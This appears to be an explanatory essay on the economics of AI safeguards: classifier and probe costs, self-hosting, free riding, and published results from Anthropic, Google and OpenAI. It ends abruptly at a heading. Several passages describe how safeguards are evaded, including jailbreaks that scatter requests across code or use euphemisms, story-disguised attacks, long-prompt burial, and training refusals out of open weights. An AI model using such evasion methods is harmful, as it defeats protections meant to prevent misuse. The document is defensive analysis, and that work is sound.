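# Economies of scale in AI safeguards, and who pays when models are self-hosted

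## What AI safeguards consist of and where they run

AI safeguards are measures that prevent, detect or stop the misuse of an AI model. Large language models, the systems behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These abilities also help people run scams, break into computers or make weapons, so companies that offer the models use filters, monitoring software and staff who investigate abuse.

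How much of this protection applies to a user depends on who runs the model. In a hosted deployment, the developer or a cloud company runs it, and users reach it over a network. The host can monitor all requests and spread the cost of safeguards over all its customers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Self-hosting means running a model on hardware the operator owns or rents, where the developer can't see how it is used. Growth in self-hosting causes fragmentation, meaning that a given amount of AI use is spread over many independent operators. Each operator must pay for the protection again, use someone else's, or go without.

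Centralisation may make safeguards cheaper, because a large host may pay less per query for the same filter. It may also make them better, because a large host sees more of an attacker's activity and may catch attackers whom a small operator would never recognise. A separate question is who bears the expense or harm when centralisation ends: the operators, their users, the developers who published the weights, or strangers harmed by misuse.

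### The safeguards in order

Before the model receives any requests, the developer trains it to refuse harmful ones. The cost of this training is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the number of queries. This training is also the only safeguard included in the weights when a developer publishes them, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away.

The next safeguard is the safety classifier, a model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the costs of building and running a traditional classifier. Staff collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe text and label them under a written policy. The classifier learns from the labels and never receives the policy itself. It is then fast and cheap to run, but gathering the examples takes time and money, and the classifier must be retrained whenever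 the policy changes.

OpenAI's newer internal tool, Safety Reasoner, reads a written policy and the content to be judged, then reasons about whether the content complies. Staff can change a rule by rewriting it. This approach has a higher marginal cost, the cost of protecting one more query. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing. That figure is a peak, since OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks. To limit the cost, the company first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out content in sensitive fields such as biology, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also found that the older method, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples, can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy alone.

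A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. It needs access to the running model, which customers of a hosted service normally don't have.

Filters of this sort mostly check one exchange at a time, and a single exchange can look harmless. Someone writing malicious software may ask for it in twenty innocent-looking pieces, or open a new account after each refusal. Account-level abuse detection looks for patterns across exchanges, such as what one account has asked over several weeks, which accounts share a payment card, and which odd prompts appear in many places at once. Building the system is a fixed cost, while storing and searching the records costs more as traffic grows. Scale could plausibly improve detection as well as lower its cost per request, because an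 operator with little traffic has few patterns to find.

When software flags material, human investigators read it, decide whether it shows abuse, ban the account if it does, and sometimes warn other companies or the police. Most of the cost of this work grows with the number of cases, so doubling the traffic may nearly double it. But investigators also produce threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods that helps others detect them), which can shorten later cases.

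Red teaming, paid or organised attempts to make a system fail so that its owner can fix the failures, tests all of these layers. Developers do it before release and continue afterwards, as users discover new tricks. Each round is a fixed cost, the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million, and developers incur it again with every new model and every substantial change to the filters.

### What scale does to the cost

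Economies of scale occur when an operator's average cost falls as the volume it serves rises. Suppose a classifier costs $1 million to build and 0.01 cents to run on each query. The average cost per query is the building cost divided by the number of queries, plus the running cost. An operator with a billion queries pays about 0.11 cents per query, while one with a million queries pays just over a dollar, about 900 times as much. If a thousand of these smaller operators each build their own classifier, they spend $1 billion in total to protect the same billion queries.

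Once an operator is so large that the building cost per query is negligible, further growth saves almost nothing, because only the running cost remains. The advantage of size also shrinks if somebody pays the building cost and gives the result away, as OpenAI did when it published two gpt-oss-safeguard models for anyone to use and modify.

A free classifier still needs a machine to run on. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft by yjernite, puts the base cost of renting a modest graphics processor at $500 a month. Such a processor can run most compressed models of up to 32 billion parameters, a range that includes the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which has 20 billion. A small operator that rents one around the clock pays the $500 whether it checks ten prompts a day or ten thousand, so computing that is a marginal cost for a large host is closer to a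 fixed cost for this operator.

An operator that runs a model without safeguards saves their full cost, while much of the resulting harm may fall on people outside the transaction, which makes it an externality. Operators may also free ride on protection that others pay for.

### Four ways a model reaches its users

The simplest way to use a model is through the developer's own service, such as ChatGPT. The second is through a cloud company, which resells the model to its own customers and divides the work of safeguarding it with the developer by contract.

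Open weights add a third route, in which a company hosts someone else's model for paying customers. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, treats three such firms, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, as bellwethers of the business. Customers often reach these hosts through a router, a service that passes each request to one of many providers. Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, describe OpenRouter, which chooses among more than 80 providers using live measurements of each. One person's requests may therefore go to several hosts. Unless the router tells the hosts who sent each request, none of them can piece together the pattern that account-level detection needs.

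Self-hosting is the fourth route. The operator may be a bank with its own data centre, a hobbyist with a good laptop, or a company that rents a server and installs the model there.

| Form of deployment | Who can see the traffic | Who can change the safeguards | Who can cut off a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Resale through a cloud | The cloud company; the developer as far as the contract allows | The developer for the model's training; either company for the filters, depending on the contract | The cloud company; the developer if the contract gives it that power |
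| Third party hosting open weights | The host, and any router in between | The host; also a customer who brings a retrained version | The host or router, each from its own service only |
| Self-hosting | The operator | The operator | The operator, for its own users |

The last column matters most for deliberate abuse. A user banned from a developer's own service may be unable to find the model elsewhere, but a user banned by one host of open weights can switch to another host or download the model. An abuser who self-hosts the model controls the safeguards meant to stop them. A cloud company can shut down a rented server if it learns of the abuse, but it cannot recall the weights.

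### How much use runs on open-weight and self-hosted models

Most of the striking figures of 2026 come from routers and count tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway that connects its customers' software to many models. Open-weight models processed 11% of the gateway's tokens in April and 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The share was 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) gives 56% for August.

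Through July, Vercel's token shares covered only four laboratories that serve their own open-weight models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. All of those tokens ran on services controlled by the models' developers, the most centralised arrangement in the table, so the shares shouldn't be read as a measure of fragmentation. The later figure of 56% is comparable with the earlier months only if the method stayed the same.

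In the gateway data for July, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens but 8.6% of spending. Vercel calculates that their price was about a seventh of that of the leading closed models, so a safeguard check that costs the same per token takes up about seven times as large a share of the price.

In July 2026 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gave a broader-sounding figure when it announced that open models power roughly a third of real-world AI usage and capture 4% of the revenue. But Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that the underlying analysis draws on a dataset of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter. If the estimate of a third comes from that dataset, it describes developers who use a router, and they are the most inclined to shop around.

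Routers also carry less of the traffic than their prominence suggests. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or about 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Fireworks announced that it serves more than 40 trillion a day on customers' customised models alone, and Lambert expects its total to be well above 100 trillion. The big cloud companies probably host a great deal of open-weight use too, but Lambert has not seen a breakdown from them, and he calls all available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

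National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that closed models ran 87% of enterprise workloads in mid-2025. A year later, Vercel found that about one in eight of its gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, this time counting by model, regardless of which company served it. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who tracks OpenRouter's data, still describes open models as a fraction of overall use. Their share of all AI traffic is clearly growing, but it is probably well below the share measured on routers.

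There is less evidence on self-hosting, because a query that never leaves the operator's machines doesn't pass through a gateway where it could be counted. None of the figures above gives self-hosting's share of tokens, and the nearest substitute is its share of organisations. Wiz Research (2026), in *State of AI in the Cloud 2026*, examined configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025 and found self-hosted models in at least 63% of organisations. That figure counts each organisation once, whether it answers millions of queries or has a small model sitting idle. Of the organisations with self-hosted models, 68% had received at least some of them bundled inside other firms' software, and 18% had only bundled models. Wiz Research suggests that some of these organisations may not fully realise they are running a model, in which case they are unlikely to have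 bought a safeguard for it.

*Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a survey that the research firm SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026, covering 1,494 developers who add AI functions to their applications. While 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, only 51% of open-model users had them in production, compared with 63% of closed-model users. The open-model users complained mainly about deployment, maintenance and infrastructure, which a hosted service handles for the developer. The production rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, but the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData concludes that individual companies cannot solve the problem simply by spending more. The survey didn't cover safeguards, so it is at most a hint that they would meet the same difficulty.

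Downloads are the least precise measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main public library for them, and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. About three quarters were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on modest hardware. The report finds that downloads move broadly in step with the other usage data, which makes them a fair guide to which models are popular, but they are a poor guide to how much each model is used. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds one to the count, while an automated test that downloads the same files every night adds 365 a year.

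## Economic models of scale, sharing and free riding

The effect of the number of self-hosting operators on the cost of safeguards follows from each operator's average cost per query. This average is F/q + c, where F is the operator's fixed cost, c is its marginal cost and q is the number of queries it handles in a year.

### The cost of a hundred separate operators

Suppose, for illustration, that a full set of safeguards costs $2 million a year to build and maintain and $50 per million queries to run, and users send 10 billion queries a year. The running cost is $500,000 a year however many operators split the traffic, so the total cost depends only on how many times someone pays the $2 million.

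| Arrangement | Fixed cost | Running cost | Total | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $250 |
| 100 equal operators, each on its own | $200 million | $0.5 million | $200.5 million | $20,050 |
| 100 equal operators sharing 90% of the fixed cost | $21.8 million | $0.5 million | $22.3 million | $2,230 |

If 100 operators share, they pay once for $1.8 million of common work, such as a base classifier, and each spend another $200,000 on work they can't share, which adds $20 million. Sharing cuts their combined bill by almost nine tenths, but together they still pay about nine times what a single operator would. To pay no more than twice as much as the single operator, they would have to share nearly 99% of the fixed cost.

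The formula assumes that every operator gets equally good protection, so it understates the advantage of a large host that also catches more abuse.

### Who has a reason to buy

Suppose the safeguards save each of the hundred operators $100,000 a year, through less fraud and fewer angry customers, and spare outsiders $400,000 of harm per operator. Society then gains $500,000 per operator. An operator that builds everything itself pays about $2 million, which is more than the protection is worth to everyone combined. With 90% of the fixed cost shared, its own cost falls to about $205,000, or $223,000 if it also pays an equal part of the common work. Society now gains from the purchase, but the operator still pays at least $205,000 to save $100,000. If all hundred operators act in their own interest and go without safeguards, society misses out on a net benefit of $27.7 million a year.

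Sharing reduces how large an operator must be before it will adopt safeguards voluntarily. In this example, safeguards save the operator $1,000 per million queries and cost $50 to run, which leaves $950 per million to cover its fixed cost. The operator breaks even at about 2.1 billion queries a year without sharing and 210 million with it. Each of the hundred operators handles only 100 million, so none breaks even in either case.

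A single operator with all the traffic would save $10 million by spending $2.5 million, so it would buy the safeguards out of self-interest. It would still ignore the $40 million benefit to outsiders when deciding whether to do more. For example, it would not buy an extra measure that cost $1 million, saved it $500,000 and saved outsiders $2 million.

Large firms may therefore still spend too little on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that firms tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects. Its evidence came from economic theory and other industries, because direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking at the time. The report also notes that developers have an incentive to invest in safety, since they may lose their users' trust if a risky model causes trouble.

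Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models these incentives for one provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. The provider's training protects all its customers at once, so the return on it grows with the number of customers. In a large enough market, the provider spends so much on safety training that the firms spend nothing. In smaller markets, firms spend less as the provider spends more, but total protection never falls as a result.

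The provider may still invest less than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because access fees give it only part of the benefit. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to invest more, but each negotiates its own fee, and these separate negotiations don't produce the extra payment.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and open-weight models. In Tsoy's basic economic model, the access fee is a provider's only reason to invest. A developer that gives its weights away collects no fee from self-hosters, so the argument implies that self-hosters give it no reason to invest.

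Economists disagree about whether a weak legal minimum standard would make AI safer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests first and specialists who then adapt its work, and finds that a weak standard can lower safety there. Tsoy adds competition among the firms and bargaining over fees, and finds no such effect. Minimum standards raise safety investment in this model, although very strict ones may drive the provider out of the market.

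### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Whether one operator's neglect endangers the others depends on how their efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) analyses three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out in 1983. Each participant chooses how much effort to make, pays for it, and benefits if the shared system holds. The probability that it holds may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). In Varian's example of a city's defences, the strength of a wall may depend on all the work that went into it or on its lowest point, and if there are several walls, only the highest may matter.

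Pooled threat intelligence is close to the total-effort case. One host sees a scammer's payment card, another sees the same scammer's prompts, and each sighting adds to what the group knows. Red teaming also fits, as long as different testers find different flaws. Varian shows that in this case the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free ride. Each participant has a level of security beyond which more isn't worth paying for. That level is highest for the participant with the highest ratio, so once it is reached, the others have no reason to add anything. But that participant counts only its own benefit, so it provides less security than would be best for the group. If identical operators join, total effort stays the same while the amount that would be best for the group rises.

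A finished classifier and a fix for a flaw that a red team has found are both best-shot safeguards. Everyone who can copy the best version benefits from it, and an inferior version adds nothing. Fragmentation does little damage here if one organisation has enough at stake to do the work and lets others use the result. That organisation is still likely to spend less than the group would want, because the incentives are the same as under total effort, with one contributor and many free riders.

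Bans on abusive users are closer to the weakest-link case, since a user whom one host turns away can move to the most lenient. No participant gains by exceeding the effort of the least motivated one, so the others match it. Varian finds that if costs vary, adding participants makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. Identical participants would choose the socially best level of effort regardless of their number, but operators range from banks to hobbyists. Varian also assumes that everyone wants the system to hold. An abuser who self-hosts an open-weight model doesn't, so the lowest effort is zero regardless of what other operators spend.

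Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot, and laboratory evidence supports the distinction. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), subjects behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules when they chose in turn, but made only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal when they chose simultaneously.

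Most safeguards probably lie between the extremes. Cornes (2007) analyses "weaker-link" and "better-shot" cases, in which the lowest or highest contribution, respectively, matters more than the others but does not alone determine the outcome. Bans may well be a weaker-link case, because some abusers give up after a refusal instead of looking for another host.

The order in which people act matters too. A developer that publishes weights moves first, and operators see what protection it has provided before choosing their own. Varian shows that under total effort, a first mover can sometimes do nothing and leave the work to someone who cares less. Security is then no higher than when everyone chooses at once. His remedy is to fine the participant who can prevent failure most cheaply, known in law as the least-cost avoider.

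Varian also considers an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to keep it away. In the opposite case, the defender spends all it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A small operator has less to protect than a large host, so if both face the same attacker and the same cost of effort, the small operator is more likely to end up in this losing position.

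### Whether sharing replaces spending

Two models from the early 2000s describe what firms do when they can pool security information through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where firms in a sector exchange threat intelligence. The models lead to nearly opposite conclusions about whether sharing makes firms spend less on security.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each minimise their expected loss from a breach plus their spending on security. Firm 1 minimises P(x₁, θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁, where x₁ is its own spending, L₁ is its loss from a breach, and P is the probability of a breach. Firm 2 shares a fraction θ₂ of its security information, so θ₂x₂ is the part of firm 2's spending that helps firm 1.

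In the simplest version, a dollar of help from the other firm is worth as much to a firm as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of its information. Each now spends $6.67 million and receives help worth $3.33 million, so both are as secure as before at two thirds of the cost.

Under more general assumptions, firms that share still spend no more than they did alone, but their security may rise or fall. In one numerical example, a firm with a potential loss of 100 cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares, and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is better off because it saves more on security than it loses through the extra risk. People whose data the firm holds may face the extra risk and gain nothing in return.

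If an outside body could enforce sharing at no cost, the two firms' combined costs would fall, but they would still spend too little on security because neither counts the benefit to the other. When the firms choose for themselves how much to share, both share nothing, because the more firm 1 shares, the less firm 2 spends and the less it has to share in return. Gordon and colleagues reach this result without including the most obvious reason for secrecy, which is that a firm may profit when a competitor suffers a breach.

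*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) focuses on competition between two firms that sell similar but not identical products. The firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing is risky because news of a firm's breaches may leak and scare off its customers. But customers also become more willing to buy when they know that firms are cooperating on security, a benefit that Gordon and colleagues don't consider. With higher demand, the firms have less need to undercut each other.

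In that case, when one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both, as long as a rival's investment doesn't draw away too many customers. The effect is stronger for large firms, which spread the benefit over more sales, and in markets where products are close substitutes, because firms there gain more from weaker price competition.

The result depends on how customers react. If sharing makes them less willing to buy, the only symmetric outcome in the model is no sharing. The result also depends on which kind of cost falls. Firms have more reason to share information that lowers a fixed cost. If the information instead lowers the cost of each sale, the rival can also cut its price, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share less. If that effect is strong enough, one firm's sharing leads the other to share less, and the free riding that Gordon and colleagues describe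 returns.

Their optimism therefore applies best to large AI hosts with corporate customers, who may ask about security before they sign a contract. It is weaker even for these hosts if the shared information mainly reduces costs that grow with traffic, such as investigations, and customers choose among hosts largely on price. Neither a bank that runs a model for its own staff nor a hobbyist has buyers of model access to reassure. Gordon and colleagues' economic model fits them better, and it predicts that they will use what others share and offer little themselves.

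In both models, firms left to themselves nevertheless share less than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose add that a club run to maximise its members' joint profit would do better than firms acting alone but still share too little, because it ignores part of the benefit to customers. Neither calculation includes strangers harmed by misuse, who bear most of the harm in the worked case above.

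Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the losses that breaches cause the other members, and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would be if everyone behaved ideally. This would align each member's interest with the group's. But to set the subsidy, the organiser would need to know every member's potential losses and how its spending affects its risk. *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* suggests a simpler scheme for companies that remove fraudulent websites, a club in which members who receive more than they give pay the others.

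### Correlated failure

A shared safeguard can fail for all its users at once. Such failures are correlated, meaning that a failure in one place makes failure elsewhere more likely, usually because both depend on the same component. An average cost per query doesn't reflect this risk.

Cloudflare (2025) describes one such failure in detail. The company carries and filters traffic for its customers' websites, and its bot-detection model estimates whether a request comes from a person or a machine. The model relies on a file that Cloudflare updates every few minutes and sends to its whole network. On 18 November 2025 a database change doubled the size of the file, which then exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, and most core traffic stopped for about three hours. On an older version of the software, requests still went through, but all of them received a score of zero, so customers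 who had set rules against bots blocked many real people. Cloudflare sends out the file quickly because attackers change tactics quickly, but this also meant that the fault spread quickly across its whole network.

Deliberate attacks can also exploit uniformity. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had left most of the world's computers open to the same viruses. They distinguished redundancy from diversity. Spare machines protect against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach them all through a shared flaw.

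By this reasoning, fragmented hosting adds no diversity if every host uses the same tools. A thousand self-hosters who download the same free classifier share its blind spots, and each must install any fix, whereas a central host installs it once. Separate classifiers may also fail together if their developers started from the same base model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research by Bommasani and colleagues, who measured how far systems built on shared components reject the same people.

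Diversity also has a drawback, because it makes an abuser more likely to find at least one filter that fails. Suppose a new trick has a 10% chance of defeating any given filter. If a hundred operators use the same filter, the trick has a 10% chance of working on all of them and otherwise works on none. If they use filters that fail independently, about ten will fail, and a failure of all hundred is practically impossible. But an abuser who can try every operator is then almost certain (99.997%) to find one that lets the request through. Independent filters are therefore better when harm grows with the number of operators hit at once, as in an attack on their customers, but worse when a single success is enough to do the damage, as with instructions for a weapon.

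In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer (2005) accepts that it is defensible either to embrace uniformity, because identical systems allow consistent management of risk, or to avoid it, so that some systems survive an attack.

Research on hiring software offers further arguments for and against sharing. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, discuss a 2021 model in which two employers each hire one candidate. Each employer does better by using a shared, more accurate ranking, whatever the other does. Yet the average quality of the two people hired can be higher if both employers use their own less accurate rankings, because independent judgements add information. The result doesn't transfer directly to safety filters, because the second employer must choose from the candidates the first has left, whereas filters don't compete for a limited pool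 of prompts. But a second, independent judgement is still valuable when two filters check the same request.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that uniformity is less harmful than its critics believe. They argue in part that the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs, so a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. They accept that this argument fails if employers hire everyone above a fixed score. A safety classifier normally works in a similar way, since it applies a fixed threshold and has no quota of prompts to approve. If all hosts use the same classifier and it wrongly flags a nurse's question about overdoses, every host will refuse to answer it.

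They also suggest combining several algorithms into one, which would keep some of the benefits of diversity and make the system harder to game, but they doubt whether this is practical in hiring. For AI safeguards, running three classifiers on every query would roughly triple the cost of classification, though the operator could reduce this by reserving the extra checks for suspicious cases.

It is hard to say how much diversity existing filters provide. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), the measured correlation between models depends on which models and questions researchers choose and on how much agreement they expect from independent models. Two classifiers may miss the same prompt because they share a flaw or because the prompt is difficult for any classifier.

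### Market power and local knowledge

Economies of scale also protect large operators from competition. In the worked case, an entrant with 100 million queries a year would pay $20,050 per million for safeguards, while an established host with all the traffic would pay $250. A rule requiring everyone to buy the full set could therefore strengthen the host's position. Once customers depend on a dominant supplier, the supplier may use security to justify keeping them. Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft had made its programs hard to replace by tying them together more tightly than engineering required. They warned that efforts to improve security must not make customers more dependent on the company.

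Pooling among smaller operators carries a related risk, since competitors who meet to coordinate security may also coordinate prices. Under Gal-Or and Ghose's formulas, if a firm's sales respond half as strongly to its rival's price as to its own, collusion raises prices by 50% for a given level of security. Gal-Or and Ghose recommend letting firms agree on what they share but forbidding them to agree on prices.

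One benefit of market power may be greater investment in safety. In Tsoy's model, a provider with more bargaining power generally invests more because it keeps more of what safety is worth to its customers.

A central operator may also know less about what counts as abuse in a particular setting. A request to write malicious code may be routine at a security company but alarming on a homework site, and a phrase that sounds like a threat in one community may be a joke in another. Tsoy models this gap by making a firm's own training examples more useful than the provider's. N examples from the provider are only as useful as N^ρ of the firm's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ were one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples would be as useful as 100 of the firm's.

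Centralised safeguards can still use some of this knowledge. A host can let customers adjust its rules, and a shared model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can apply a policy written by the operator. Someone must still write that policy, test it on local traffic and decide borderline cases. In the worked case, these tasks are part of the 10% of the fixed cost that operators can't share.

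## Experiments on the cost and accuracy of safety classifiers

The worked cases above used invented costs, but experiments at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI give real figures for one safeguard, the safety classifier. Checking a query with a classifier can now add as little as 1% to the computing needed to answer it. Building the classifier still takes labelled examples, expert staff and testing, and developers repeat much of this work for each new model.

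### From a quarter of the computing bill to about 1%

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described its first system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system was mainly meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training to refuse) about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of rules about what the model may discuss, used Claude to generate examples from those rules, and trained two classifiers on the examples, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, which Anthropic estimated from the cost per token on a random sample of real queries.

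Attackers could exploit the fact that the two classifiers worked separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some testers scattered a harmful request across pieces of code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic responded with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It was harder to evade but needed 50% more computing than the earlier pair.

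Anthropic then added a check that runs before it and takes less compute. In the final version, this check is a probe. While a language model produces each token, every layer computes a list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight fixed in training and adds up the results. A high total means the exchange looks harmful. The system averages these totals over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word can't trigger it.

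If the average passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of production traffic reached this classifier over one month. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low because a false alarm at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

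The probe adds little computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give an example using Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter version takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

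The table compares four systems. It sets the computing cost of Anthropic's reconstruction of the earlier system at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

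Part of the saving came from ordinary engineering. A newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier cost a third as much as its predecessor, which would bring the 150 down to about 50. Screening with the probe accounts for the remaining factor of about 14. In some 1,700 hours of red teaming, testers also found fewer serious flaws per attempt in the final system than in any of the others.

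The 3.5% figure is relative to the cost of the earlier system, not the cost of running the model. Anthropic puts the absolute overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The two figures agree fairly well, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%.

The overhead of a safety classifier depends on the size of the model it protects. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) calculates the cost of a two-stage system as C₁ + f × C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the first and second checks and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. In its example, a probe costs 0.1% as much as the protected model, and a fairly large classifier costs 25% as much. If 5.5% of traffic reaches the classifier, the total overhead is about 1.5%. If the protected model is only as large as the classifier, the overhead rises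 to 5.6%. Operators of small models therefore save proportionally less than Anthropic does.

Refusals fell less sharply than cost. On production traffic, they fell by roughly a third, from 0.073% with the reconstructed earlier system to 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, with the final system. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, but this compares the final rate with the first generation's 0.38%, which was the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations. The production comparison is also imperfect, because the systems protected different versions of Claude.

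Combining the two scores also helps with correlated failure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts than the scores of two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier together also missed fewer attacks than the two classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. A probe therefore provides a fairly independent second check at almost no cost, whereas each extra classifier in the earlier example added its full cost again.

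A two-stage system has a weak point, because an attacker who gets past the first check never faces the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a probe that performs well on old attacks may do worse against people deliberately trying to beat it.

### Results from Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions about cost when it tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work. The probes cost over 10,000 times less than asking a language model to judge each prompt. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash alone and produced fewer errors, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since put probes into its Gemini products.

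The error measure in that comparison gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and it doesn't show large differences between types of attack. The researchers' preferred probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, and Flash missed 8.7%. But when another AI model disguised each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed about twice as many attacks as Flash when the attacks developed over several turns of conversation.

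A standard classifier design trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks buried in very long ones. Training on long prompts reduced this to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues then devised a probe that picks out the most suspicious short stretch of text, and it missed only 3% without training on long prompts. The probe is a good example of a best-shot safeguard because Google paid for the research and anyone can now copy the design.

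The training data are harder to copy. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled the attacks, and the harmless examples included real traffic from Google's products, with personal information removed. Unlike a large host, a new operator has no such traffic.

OpenAI's safety reasoning uses far more computing than a probe. At its peak it took 16% of total computing, which adds 19% to the computing used for everything else, close to the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first system. The comparison with Anthropic's 1% is loose because that figure is not a peak and covers one system for one group of dangers. OpenAI also uses its reasoning model on images and Sora 2 videos, checking them step by step as they are generated. To avoid delaying users, it sometimes runs the check alongside the answer and intervenes if it finds a problem.

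Safety reasoning suits operators whose rules change often, while a probe suits those with heavy traffic and stable rules, provided someone has paid to train it.

### Cheaper checks and the advantage of size

A lower marginal cost does little for a small operator that must build its own safeguards. In the earlier worked case, a full set cost $2 million a year to build and maintain, plus $50 per million queries to run. Suppose probes cut the $50 to $2.50. The single operator with 10 billion queries pays $202.50 per million instead of $250, a saving of 19%. An operator with 100 million queries pays $20,002.50 per million instead of $20,050, a saving of about 0.2%. The small operator used to pay about 80 times as much per query as the large one, and it now pays about 99 times as much.

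The gap shrinks if someone else pays the fixed cost and shares the result. With a shared probe, a small operator also avoids needing the separate graphics processor that a free classifier may require, because the probe runs on the machine that already runs the model. Labelled examples make up a large part of a probe's fixed cost, and operators can pool them.

### How many labels a probe needs

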